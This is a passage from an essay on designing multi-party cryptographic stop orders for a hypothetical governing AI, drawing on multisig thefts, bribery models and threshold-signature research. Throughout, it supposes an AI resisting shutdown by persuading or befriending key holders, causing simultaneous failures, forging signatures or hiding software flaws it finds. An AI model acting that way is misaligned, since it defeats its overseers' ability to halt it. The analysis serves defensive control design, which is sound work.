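IANA treats a missing quorum as a fault to repair. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has a section on what to do when crypto officers are unavailable, and the key management policy requires emergency procedures for the same problem. This is right for a service that everyone wants to keep running. But under a running licence, a deliberate refusal to sign may look the same as absence, and a recovery plan that works around missing signatures would then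 override the refusal. The founding agreement would have to let a holder formally record a refusal and forbid anyone to use the emergency procedure to override it.

ICANN's side also controls far more than the nine bodies should let any one organisation control. It selects the crypto officers, although from outside its own ranks, and keeps the HSMs, the officers' cards and the encrypted backups in its buildings. Representatives of ICANN and its affiliate make up the committee that can amend the practice statement, and that committee alone decides which changes are important enough to announce in advance. The officers are a check on misuse, particularly with cameras running, but they have little independent power if the operator works against them.

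In 2008, before the DNS root had a key, the US government considered a design that would have divided control of the key further. Under *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, two or more organisations would each have held a share of the root key, and some number of them would have had to act together to use it. This design is much closer to what a governing AI would need, but it has never been used for the DNS root.

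The DNS root key ceremony has never faced opposition from the system that the key controls. Criminals and governments might want to steal the key, but the root zone can't try to influence the crypto officers, as an AI might by befriending them, offering to schedule their flights or suggesting that a ceremony is unnecessary. The officers also have almost nothing to decide, since they meet to approve a routine request that has nearly universal support. Sixty-two ceremonies are good evidence that people can look after a shared key for sixteen years, through a pandemic and a change of hardware. They are very little evidence of whether five or six institutions would sign an order that a capable AI, and perhaps a good part of the public, was urging them to reject.

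## How do arrangements with several key holders fail?

The DNS root's crypto officers have never faced much opposition. Cryptocurrency companies have tested shared keys more harshly, because anyone who gets around their k-of-n rules can take the money within minutes. In most of the best-documented thefts, the attacker got valid signatures from real keys without breaking the cryptography, though the simplest failure involved no attacker.

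### A lost key

In the autumn of 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional society for cryptographers, held an online election for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025). It used Helios, a voting system that encrypts every vote. Three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each with part of the decryption key, under a 3-of-3 rule that required all three to take part before anyone could read the result.

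Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees uploaded their part of the decryption, but the third had irretrievably lost their key, so no one could recover the tally. The association voided the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, with the same voters and candidates (Turner, 2025, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*).

The association had required all three trustees so that no two could rig the result or read individual votes. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. If each trustee independently has a 1% chance of losing a key during an election, a 3-of-3 rule fails about 3% of the time and a 2-of-3 rule about 0.03%. For the rerun, IACR adopted 2-of-3 and gave trustees clearer written instructions. The trustee who had lost the key resigned.

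The new rule no longer prevents two trustees from colluding, which was the purpose of the old one. One reader pointed this out in the comments on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), and another proposed having five trustees and requiring three. That rule looks better because it prevents any two trustees from colluding and still works if two keys are lost. It requires finding two more trustees, but with the same 1% risk of each trustee losing a key, it would fail only about once in 100,000 elections.

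IACR could ask its members to vote again, but people who discover a lost key while trying to halt a governing AI may not get a second attempt. An annual check like IANA's would reveal many losses in time, though a holder can still lose a key the day after the check.

### Nine keys, but not nine holders

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Its bridge, a service for moving coins between blockchains, held players' money. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. On 23 March 2022, an attacker collected five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a currency tied to the dollar), together worth more than half a billion dollars.

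Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis staff faced constant spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to particular people) and that the attacker got in through one employee. That gave the attacker four signatures, one short of a quorum.

The fifth came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf because Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later, an attacker inside Sky Mavis's systems could therefore get Axie DAO's signature as well, and so obtain all five required signatures by breaking into one company.

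According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis originally chose a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin raised the threshold to 8-of-9 and replaced all of Sky Mavis's validators. It also planned to have 21 validators within about three months and eventually more than 100.

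The small number of validators, which Ronin called the root cause, seems to be only part of the problem. Under an 11-of-21 rule, a company that ran ten validators and could sign for one more would create the same weakness. Raising the threshold would have stopped this attack, but under an 8-of-9 rule any two validators can block a withdrawal. That is tolerable for a bridge, but if the same rule applied to a stop order, two bodies could keep a dangerous AI running.

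The nine bodies overseeing an AI would also be tempted to sign for one another, perhaps while one of them moved offices or replaced its equipment. Any permission to do so should expire automatically and appear in a register that all nine can read, as should any shortcut that bypasses the quorum. In November 2026, a thief took $6.45 million from a shared cryptocurrency wallet, apparently without meeting its threshold. CoinGape's *Gnosis Safe Wallet Drained of $6.45M in Suspected Hack* (2026) attributes the theft to an add-on that lets owners give a single key limited power to spend.

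Multichain, another bridge, had a more extreme form of the same weakness. It used MPC to split its keys among a network of computers. In July 2023, about $125 million left the bridge without the team's approval. Multichain then announced that Chinese police had detained its chief executive in May and taken his computers and phones. All the servers holding the key shares ran under his personal cloud account, so the rest of the team couldn't get into them. The arrangement let someone move the money but left the people responsible for it unable to intervene.

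Storing the keys together can defeat a good threshold. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline*, which relies on public reporting, includes a $36 million theft from Humanity Protocol in June 2026. The project had a 3-of-6 rule and a 3-of-5 rule, but the keys for both were on one laptop.

### One fault that affects everyone

Earlier calculations assumed that each of the nine bodies had an independent 10% chance of being unavailable. On that assumption, a 5-of-9 stop order fails 0.09% of the time. Now add a 2% chance that a single fault, such as a flaw in the signing device they all use, disables all nine at once. The order fails if that happens, or if it doesn't and five bodies are unavailable anyway:

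0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0009 = 0.021, or about 2.1%

The shared fault makes failure more than twenty times as likely. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding holders doesn't help, because a 51-of-101 rule would still fail at least 2% of the time if all 101 used the same device, and neither does lowering the threshold.

Using different equipment does. Suppose three suppliers each make the devices for three of the nine bodies, and each supplier independently has a 2% chance of a fault that disables all its devices. One faulty supplier then leaves six working bodies, which is enough if no more than one of them is unavailable for some other reason. The table shows how often a 5-of-9 stop order would fail:

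| | Each body unavailable 10% of the time | Each body unavailable 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No shared fault | 0.09% | 0.003% |
| One supplier for all nine bodies | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Three suppliers, three bodies each | 0.86% | 0.31% |

Halving the rate at which bodies are unavailable cuts failures by almost two thirds when there are three equipment suppliers, but hardly reduces them when there is only one. Drills and spare staff are therefore much more useful once the equipment is diverse.

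The threshold has to account for groups of key holders that could be compromised together. A corrupt supplier that controls three bodies' devices can forge an order under a 3-of-9 rule and block one under a 7-of-9 rule, but it can do neither if the threshold is four, five or six. The founders could do the same calculation for every group of bodies with something in common, such as a cloud provider, a military alliance or a power grid.

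Shared faults affect forgery in the same way. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw exposes all nine keys, even a 9-of-9 rule leaves at least a 1% chance that a thief can forge an order. Chainflip, a cryptocurrency exchange service, required 100 of its 150 validators to sign and changed its key every three days. *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that a thief still took about $12 million with a transaction signed by that key. Chainflip said it had found how the key was exposed and prevented a repeat, but had not published the explanation. A flaw in something the validators shared seems more likely than 100 separate thefts within three days, but this is a guess without the details.

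A 2% chance might be reasonable for an accident, but it would be far too low if a governing AI resisted shutdown and ran the telephone network, maintained the bodies' computers or wrote the software in their signing devices. The AI could then make all nine bodies fail together, at a time it chose.

### Signers who can't read what they sign

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The money was in a multisig wallet, which pays out only when a set number of people sign. The security company Trail of Bits reported the same day, in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), that the required signers approved the transfer believing it was routine. Two weeks earlier, the company's Josselin Feist had predicted that any billion-dollar theft that year would result from poor operational security rather than a flaw in a smart contract, the program that controls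 funds on a blockchain.

Trail of Bits first thought that the attackers had broken into several signers' devices. Bybit's investigators later traced the deception to tampered code in the web interface of Safe, the wallet provider. This was also a common-cause failure, because one altered web page could mislead every signer, however many were required.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) identifies two weaknesses. The first is blind signing, in which the signing device doesn't show in readable form what a transaction will do. It recommends recomputing the transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and comparing it byte by byte with the hash on the signing device. The second is that the wallet accepted a type of command that runs outside code with the wallet's own permissions. The attackers used it to replace the program that controlled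 the wallet, so a single approval gave them everything in it.

A stop order should be easier to check than a payment. "Halt the system at all sites, order 17" fits on a small screen, so a simple signing device could display the exact text without relying on a web page. The hardware that receives orders could also accept only a few fixed commands. A change to the list of key holders should have its own format, so that nobody can disguise it as a routine order.

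Updates are harder, because the holders have to approve the hash of a huge file. Each holder could compute the hash on equipment from a different supplier. That would detect an attack that had given some holders a different file, but not a bad file that all nine had received and approved.

A careful key holder also needs a way to warn the others. If one of nine holders discovers that the hashes don't match and refuses to sign, the attacker can ask another holder under a 6-of-9 rule. Any holder who reports a mismatch should therefore be able to pause the session briefly while the others check. For a stop order the pause would have to be very short, or a corrupt holder could use false reports to delay the order.

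### Approvals that never expire

The theft from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, is probably the most instructive case of 2026, because signers were deceived and the signature format made the deception last. Any two of the five people on Drift's Security Council could approve an administrative change.

An ordinary Solana transaction includes a recent hash from the blockchain, and the network checks that this hash is among the latest 151 it has stored (Chen, *Solana multisig security*). The transaction therefore expires after roughly 90 seconds, according to *Drift Protocol Exploit* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. But Solana also offers "durable nonces", which let someone sign a transaction now and send it at any later time. BlockSec (2026), a blockchain security company, points out that this removes a safeguard that signers normally get by default.

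Four Pillars (2026), a research firm, gives the sequence:

1. On 23 March, the attacker set up durable nonce accounts for two council members, along with two more under the attacker's own control.
2. On 27 March, Drift moved to a new multisig for legitimate reasons. The attacker managed to reach signers of the new one as well.
3. The attacker obtained two advance signatures.
4. On 1 April, the attacker took administrative control, listed a worthless token as collateral, turned off the limits on withdrawals and drained real assets against it.

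BlockSec estimates the loss at $285.3 million. The two members seem not to have known what they were approving. BlockSec suggests phishing or misleading requests, and Crowell & Moring describe social engineering, which means tricking people instead of breaking into their machines.

An expiry date of a few days would have forced the attacker to act quickly or get new signatures. The hardware should enforce a maximum lifetime for every order, because an attacker who drafts the order will leave out the expiry date or set it decades ahead.

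Moving to a new multisig didn't help because the attacker had access to the people who held the keys. Refreshing the shares of a split key would have the same limitation, since an attacker who has fooled a holder once can fool them again after their share is replaced.

A 2-of-5 rule also made the council easy to deceive, because only two members had to be fooled. A low threshold doesn't suit a transfer of control, though it may suit a stop order. A delay before the transfer took effect would have given the other three members a chance to object.

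### Threats, bribes and secret deals

Holders who understand an order may still sign it, or refuse to, because someone has threatened or paid them. Under a 5-of-9 rule, an attacker needs five holders either to get a stop order signed or to block one. Blocking is usually easier, because people can later investigate a signature that a court was forced to give, while a power cut or an arrest may be enough to keep the court from signing. Multichain's team, for example, lost access to its servers when the police detained one man.

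A briber would start with the key holders who would accept the least money. Suppose the nine bodies would accept bribes of 1 million, 2 million and so on up to 9 million dollars. Under a 5-of-9 rule, forging a shutdown order and blocking one each require bribing five bodies. The cheapest five cost 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 million dollars, compared with 25 million for five bribes at the average price. Requiring a sixth signature raises the cost of forging an order to 21 million but lowers the cost of blocking one to 10 million, because four refusals are then enough.

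Hiding who signed can make bribery less reliable, as secret ballots do. If the bodies use threshold BLS signatures, an official who has taken money to refuse can sign anyway, and the finished order won't reveal it. The briber could get around this by promising to pay every holder only if no stop order appears by a certain date, which doesn't require knowing who signed. Separate signatures don't offer even this partial protection, since anyone can see which bodies' signatures are missing.

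Collusion is most dangerous when the holders share a secret, such as the key to an AI's weights, because a quorum can use the secret without the other holders finding out. When a quorum colludes to sign a stop order, everyone can see the signed order.

### Persuasion by the AI they oversee

An AI that wants to keep running might persuade key holders not to shut it down, without threatening or bribing them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

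In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training and instructions that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. An AI's case for staying on could therefore become less accurate as it becomes more convincing to key holders.

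Neither study tested a court or parliament deciding whether to halt the system that was talking to it. Such a body can take advice, hear the other side and make its members justify their votes, which should make it harder to sway than one person in a conversation. But a governing AI would also have advantages missing from the experiments. It might have worked with the same officials for years, and it might know what each of them cares about and supply most of the evidence they use to judge it.

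A threshold helps only if most holders would resist the AI's persuasion. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of nine bodies not to sign, and each decides independently. It then has about a 10% chance of persuading the five it needs to block a 5-of-9 stop order. If its chance with each body is 70%, its chance of blocking the order rises to about 90%. Requiring a majority makes the group more likely than a single member to go whichever way its typical member leans, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. Real holders would also talk to one another and read the same reports, so the AI might persuade several at once with a single good argument.

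The bodies could make persuasion harder by agreeing in advance on events that oblige them to sign, such as the AI concealing a copy of itself. They would then argue about whether the event had happened instead of about everything the AI does for them. The AI could still dispute the evidence or do something equally dangerous that nobody had thought to list.

### Making betrayal leave evidence

Ordinary secret sharing gives a holder little reason to fear selling a share. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises for shares, pays well and promises sellers that nobody will ever be able to prove they sold. The paper proposes a scheme in which a seller always risks leaving evidence that a court would accept.

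Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Traceable Secret Sharing*, made tracing much more efficient and showed how to do it with a version of Shamir's scheme. Take the earlier 3-of-5 example, in which the secret is 42 and the arithmetic is modulo 97. Holders 1 and 3 sell a program that contains their shares and reveals the secret to anyone who enters a third. An investigator gets hold of the program and tests it:

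1. Entering 58 as holder 5's share gives 42.
2. Entering 59 gives 6.
3. The output changed by 6 − 42 = −36, which is 61 modulo 97.

The number 61 is holder 5's recovery coefficient when the other two in the quorum are holders 1 and 3. No other pair gives 61, so the investigator can tell without opening the program that holders 1 and 3 sold their shares. In the practical scheme, each holder has a long, random, private number instead of 1, 3 or 5. That doubles the length of a share but makes it hard to frame an innocent holder.

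Tracing works only if investigators can get and test what the sellers produced. It also fails against a full quorum, because three holders in the example could recover 42 and sell it, and that number contains no trace of who recovered it.

*Secret Sharing with Snitching*, by Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), describes a scheme meant to deter a full quorum from colluding by making its members afraid of one another. Anyone who recovers the secret without permission necessarily produces proof of misconduct. A member who obtains that proof can publish it and have the others punished, for example by making them forfeit a deposit.

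Conspirators could try to get round this by using multi-party computation (MPC), so that none of them ever saw the others' shares. To prevent this, the scheme makes recovery depend on an enormous number of hash computations. One machine can do them quickly, but the scheme relies on the assumption that several machines whose owners distrust one another can't feasibly do them jointly under MPC. If that assumption holds, one machine must have access to enough information to produce the proof.

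This deters only conspirators who distrust each other and care about the penalty. Five agencies of one government could use a machine they all trusted and agree to say nothing. The threat of losing a deposit might also do little to deter a state that expected to gain control of a governing AI. The assumption could also weaken if MPC became much faster, which many researchers are working on for other reasons.

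A holder might also have a key without being free to use it. Suppose someone bribes a court to lock its signing key inside a protected computer that signs ordinary documents but refuses stop orders. The court can still pass any normal test of whether it has the key. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) calls such a key encumbered and describes ways for a holder to prove that its key is not.

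One method uses a trusted execution environment to confirm that the holder has had unrestricted access to the key. The other requires the holder to complete a large calculation involving the key within a time limit, using chips built for cryptocurrency mining. These chips are fast enough but cannot hide their inputs from their owner, so a holder who finishes in time must have been able to see the key.

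A proof of complete knowledge applies only to the moment when the holder makes it. It doesn't show that nobody else has a copy, or that the holder isn't under threat. The trusted execution method also has the weaknesses that the attacks of 2025 exposed. Such proofs also conflict with good storage. An HSM is supposed to prevent even its owner from extracting the key, so a body that could prove complete knowledge would have a key that was easier to steal.

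Snitching and tracing protect secrets, so they suit the key that decrypts an AI's weights. Complete knowledge is more relevant to signing keys. None of the three can identify a holder who is free to sign a stop order but chooses not to because of a bribe, a threat or a convincing argument from the AI. This is probably the most worrying kind of betrayal for a stop order.

### Should the holders be secret?

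Key holders are easier to attack when their identities are public. The criminals who robbed Ronin knew which company to target. The FBI attributed that theft to Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. The Paypers' *EU entity may have lost USD 106 million, says ZachXBT* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed a related North Korean group for the theft of about $6.4 billion from Binance in October 2026. According to CoinGape, Binance said that the hackers had used a fake job interview and an internal AI tool to reach its systems. Officials with keys to a governing AI could expect at least as much attention from attackers, and their own offices would probably use AI tools too.

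Anonymous holders would be harder to find, but outsiders couldn't check that they were independent. Nine anonymous holders might all work for one ministry, or one person might hold all nine keys. The public also couldn't remove a holder who refused to act, because nobody would know who it was.

Keeping the key holders' identities secret might also fail against the AI, the party from which they most need to be hidden. An AI that manages communications, payroll or travel could probably identify the holders by working out who attends the drills. It seems worse for only the AI to know who they are than for everyone to know, because the AI could then threaten or flatter them with nobody watching.

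A better arrangement is to name the key-holding bodies publicly and keep some of their staff and procedures private. A parliament could announce that it has a key without announcing who operates the device that holds it, where the device is or who is on duty this week. It could also split control of its key among several officials. Suppose any two of five officials can operate the device, and each independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unavailable. The chance that at least two are corrupt is about 2.3%, compared with 5% for a single official. The chance that fewer than two are available is about 0.05%, compared with 10% for a single official.

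The people who debate and vote on a shutdown would still be publicly known, so they could still be pressured. Keeping the signing device's staff private protects the device, so someone who wants to stop a parliament from signing has to influence the parliament itself, where more people are likely to notice.

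## Would the cryptography hold against an AI more capable than any human?

An AI more capable than any human might attack the cryptography itself instead of bribing, threatening or persuading people. Its chances of success depend on what each of the cryptography's guarantees assumes. A few guarantees hold even against unlimited computing power, but most assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and all assume that the code and devices work as intended.

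### Where intelligence doesn't help

A superintelligence that stole five Shamir shares under a 6-of-9 rule could do no better than guess the key, because five shares contain no information about it. The one-time pad and the secrecy of Pedersen's verifiable sharing are equally safe.

These guarantees can protect a stored secret, such as the key to an AI's weights, but they can't apply to any signature that anyone can check with a public key, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one passed. Petrie's blocks that share secret bits with an authoriser avoid this problem, but someone could extract those bits from the block.

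### If the mathematics gave way

Nobody has proved that forging a digital signature is hard. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open problem in mathematics. People trust these schemes because experts have looked for a fast attack for years and failed, but a more capable AI might find one.

An AI that could compute discrete logarithms quickly could derive private keys from public ones, so the threshold would offer no protection, whether the holders shared one key or had nine separate keys. The AI's forged signatures would look genuine, and it would have good reason to keep its method secret.

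A running licence is more vulnerable to forged signatures than a stop order. An AI that could forge them could issue its own licences indefinitely, but forgery wouldn't prevent the nine bodies from signing a genuine stop order. With stop orders, forgery would help the AI only if the hardware also accepted signed orders to restart, install updates or replace key holders. It would be no use against a circuit breaker that people can reset only by hand.

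AI systems have begun to find mathematical weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who didn't specialize in the field.

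HAWK's keys depend on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in it that nobody had exploited. Straznickas and Weis (2026) show that exploiting it reduces the attacker's problem to one with about half as many dimensions. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected work fell by a factor of 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as strong as their designers intended. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition a day after Anthropic published it. NIST's list of threshold proposals still includes Kettle, a threshold version of HAWK, with a write-up dated September.

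The same model improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The attack works on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It is still completely impractical, since the attacker would need 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under the same key. The slow checking is more worrying, because the model found the attack in a week but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. If someone reported a flaw in the nine bodies' signature scheme, the bodies might have to decide, before anyone could confirm the flaw, whether to replace their keys.

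HAWK was a young scheme, and the attack doesn't carry over to other lattice schemes. SIKE, another young scheme and a candidate in an earlier NIST competition, failed more badly and could be broken in an hour on a laptop. Older schemes are probably safer, but the evidence for that comes mostly from human attackers.

### What a quantum computer would break

Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let a large quantum computer factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms quickly. That would break Schnorr, EdDSA, ECDSA and BLS signatures, and therefore FROST and threshold BLS. It would also let an attacker compute the secret from the values a dealer publishes for Feldman's check. Shamir's shares would be unaffected. Hash functions and AES would lose some strength, but the 256-bit versions should still be safe.

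Nobody is known to have such a machine, but estimates of the size required keep falling. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, the estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key fell from a billion physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. In March 2026, Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 could break a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that ECDSA uses, in a few minutes. The Block's *Google warns quantum computing may break bitcoin earlier than thought* describes this as a roughly 20-fold reduction. The cryptographer Craig Costello says a quantum computer of that size is still a long way beyond current machines.

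A team from Caltech, Berkeley and the company Oratomic published a lower estimate the same month, for computers built from neutral atoms. According to akmaier's summary in *The Countdown Clock Shrinks*, 26,000 qubits might be enough if the attacker could wait a few days.

Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* gives 2029 as the company's target for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography. A draft NIST plan from November 2024 would stop allowing the vulnerable methods after 2035. AI chips made around 2030 could still be running then, and no update could protect a chip with an ECDSA public key built into its circuitry. Dalrymple therefore wants flexHEG devices to include a hardware accelerator for quantum-resistant cryptography from the start.

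Encrypted shares need protection from quantum computers sooner than signatures do. A forger can't use a quantum computer until one exists, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If six bodies received their shares of the weights key over the internet, an eavesdropper who recorded the messages could one day recover the key. The bodies can avoid this by using quantum-resistant encryption or handing over the shares in person.

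### Getting a quorum to sign with ML-DSA

NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard is ML-DSA, which is based on lattices. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) lists ML-DSA signatures at 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes, depending on the security level. An EdDSA signature is 64 bytes.

ML-DSA's signing formula looks like Schnorr's, z = y + c·s, where s is the private key, c the challenge and y a random mask. But the numbers in ML-DSA have to be small, and a small mask can't always hide c·s. Suppose the mask is between −100 and 100, and c·s is between −5 and 5. If z is 104, c·s must be at least 4. The signer therefore discards any attempt in which z falls outside −95 to 95. Every value inside that range is equally likely whatever c·s is, so the published z reveals nothing about the key.

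A single signer can easily discard a failed signing attempt. Threshold ML-DSA is difficult because a quorum has to detect the failure without any member seeing the failed value. Shamir's scheme also causes a problem because its recovery coefficients can turn small shares into large numbers.

*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, describes a scheme that writes the key as a sum of small numbers and has each signer check its own contribution. Under a 6-of-9 rule, each holder would keep 56 of these numbers, as in the padlock cabinet, but the scheme supports only up to six holders. Six signers in Taipei, Virginia, London and Seoul completed a signing attempt in about two thirds of a second, and at least half of attempts succeed.

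The amount of data rises steeply after that. The worst case is about 6 MB per signer per attempt with seven holders and 70 MB with eight. If it grew by the same factor again, nine holders would need about 800 MB each. That might be tolerable for an order they sign once in ten years, but nobody has published a tested version.

*Quorus* (Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues) uses general multi-party computation, which works for any number of signers but takes many more rounds. It also requires more than half of the signers to be honest. So if six bodies sign, it is safe against only two conspirators, while a 6-of-9 rule is supposed to withstand five.

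| Scheme | Signers | Rounds | Smallest signature | Dishonest signers it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celi and colleagues | Up to 6 | 3 per attempt | 2.4 kB | All but one |
| Quorus | Any number | 16 or 29 per attempt, after preparation | 2.4 kB | Fewer than half |
| TALUS, revised | Any number | 2, or 1 with a trusted enclave | 2.4 kB | Fewer than half in the two-round version |
| T-Raccoon | Up to 1,024 | 3 | 12.4 kB | All but one |
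| Ringtail | Up to 1,024 | 2 | 13.4 kB | All but one |

T-Raccoon and Ringtail handle large groups well, but hardware that checks ML-DSA would reject their signatures.

TALUS shows how new this field is. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) proposed a scheme that would need few rounds and allow any number of signers. *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) was submitted to a cryptography archive on 7 July 2026, the day NIST opened the talks at which Kao and Chang presented the scheme. The scheme published check values like Feldman's, but used a function that anyone can reverse with ordinary algebra, so an observer who only listened to the key generation could recover every share of the main secret.

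*A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, August 2026) found that a dishonest coordinator with k−1 accomplices could recover the key by making two quorums use the same mask and subtracting one result from the other. Kao and Chang have revised the design repeatedly, and it now limits each key to about 16,000 signatures.

*Pebble* (Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues, 2026) offers another design for small quorums. But the nine bodies don't need any of these schemes for a stop order. They could each sign with ordinary ML-DSA and have the hardware count the signatures. Six signatures at the lowest security level total 14,520 bytes, and a laptop can check them in a fraction of a millisecond. The bodies could do this now, using a published standard and without a joint protocol that they might get wrong.

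### Errors in code and devices

Even unconditional secrecy fails if the random numbers are predictable. Suppose a dealer's random number generator has a fault that limits it to four billion possible starting states. Each state produces one set of coefficients, so a thief with two shares can test every set and keep the one that fits both. A computer could do this quickly, so in practice two shares would be enough to recover the secret under a 6-of-9 rule.

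Threshold software has extra places for errors because the signers must check one another's messages. In 2023, the security company Fireblocks disclosed a group of flaws called BitForge in software for threshold ECDSA. Some affected programs skipped a check on the numbers participants exchanged during setup, which let one dishonest participant extract the others' shares over a series of signings.

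Ordinary ML-DSA software has similar problems. *Bernstein Demonstrates ML-DSA Key Recovery in Under One Second* (2026) describes attacks by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein that exploit two types of programming error. Each attack recovers a working key in under a second on one core of a laptop. Bernstein predicts that a quarter of ML-DSA libraries will have severe flaws at first release.

Correct code can also leak secrets through the device that runs it, for example in its power use or radio emissions. *Exploiting noisy single-bit leakage in ML-DSA* (Bashiri, Geuenich and Mittmann, 2026) studies attackers who learn, unreliably, a single bit of each mask. Over enough signatures, that can reveal the key. An attacker would therefore get far less leaked data from a key that signs one order in ten years than from one that signs licences every week.

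AI systems are already very good at finding software errors. The security company AISLE says its system found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL, one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries, fixed in January 2026, and five of the seven fixed in April. Three of the January flaws dated from 1998 to 2000, according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, so people had missed them for at least 25 years. Not all of these flaws would help a forger, but ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* describes one in another library, wolfSSL, that could let attackers forge the certificates that computers use to identify each other.

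This makes faulty code or equipment the most likely way for an AI to defeat the cryptography. The AI needs only one usable error, and many have been found in 2026, compared with one serious break of a signature scheme that nobody was using. Defenders benefit from the same tools. AISLE wrote the accepted fixes for half of the flaws it found, and wolfSSL says it takes an average of 36 hours to fix a reported flaw. This helps little if the flaw is in a circuit that nobody can update, or if the governing AI maintains the nine bodies' software and doesn't report the flaws it finds.

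### Can software be proved safe?

Dalrymple argues that defenders can win this contest outright through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In his view, HACMS, a project run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2013 to 2017, showed that people can build software with no exploitable bugs. He expects AI to make such proofs much less work. A lot remains to be done, such as verifying the drivers for Nvidia's chips so that they can run on seL4, a small operating system core that is already formally verified.

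The argument is strongest for small programs. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, while wolfSSL has about two million. A device that checks six signatures and opens a circuit breaker could be small enough to verify completely. A simple program can check each step of the proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They would still need to trust the checker and understand exactly what the proof establishes.

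Writing a complete specification is hard. If it doesn't mention an expiry date, a device can be proved to meet it and still accept ten-year-old signatures. The original TALUS design was claimed to be secure against k−1 corrupt signers, but Niot showed that the claim was false. A machine-checked proof would probably have exposed that mistake, but only if its definitions included everything an eavesdropper could see.

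Dalrymple himself doubts that anyone can secure hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks with the same certainty, and he notes that HACMS didn't rule out tampering in the supply chain. A proof about software assumes that the chip carries out its instructions correctly and leaks nothing. The cheap attacks on protected machines in 2025 violated that kind of assumption.

### Combining unrelated schemes

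Bernstein recommends pairing ML-DSA with Ed25519, a common form of EdDSA, so that a forger would have to break both. If one scheme had a 20% chance of being broken during the hardware's lifetime and the other had an independent 10% chance, the chance of losing both would be 2%. The true figure would be higher, because an AI that can break one is more likely to be able to break the other. A quantum computer would also break Ed25519, leaving only ML-DSA. Adding a signature based only on hash functions would help, since it depends on neither lattices nor discrete logarithms.

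The nine bodies could instead divide the schemes, with three bodies using each. Breaking one scheme would then expose three keys, too few for a 6-of-9 rule, but breaking two would expose six. Having every body sign with all three schemes is safer, although a fault in any one of a body's signing programs would then prevent it from approving a stop order.

Combining schemes is much less effective against software errors. If one device runs the code for all three, an attacker who takes over the device through a bug in any of them doesn't need to forge anything. Each extra scheme makes a mathematical break less dangerous but adds code that could contain such a bug.

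Separate devices solve most of this problem. Engineers could put two circuit breakers in series on the same power line, from different manufacturers and each checking a different scheme. The AI would have to defeat both to keep its power under a running licence, and either breaker could carry out a stop order even if the other had failed. But anyone who broke just one of the schemes could forge a halt.

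## What must law and institutions supply that keys cannot?

In Shamir's scheme, the dealer knows who the n key holders are before splitting the secret, and later schemes also take that list as given. The mathematics works equally well whether nine shares belong to independent courts and parliaments or to nine deputies of one minister. The founding agreement for a governing AI has to settle who the holders are, when they may sign and what happens when one of them disappears, and courts and governments then have to enforce it.

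### Appointing and removing key holders

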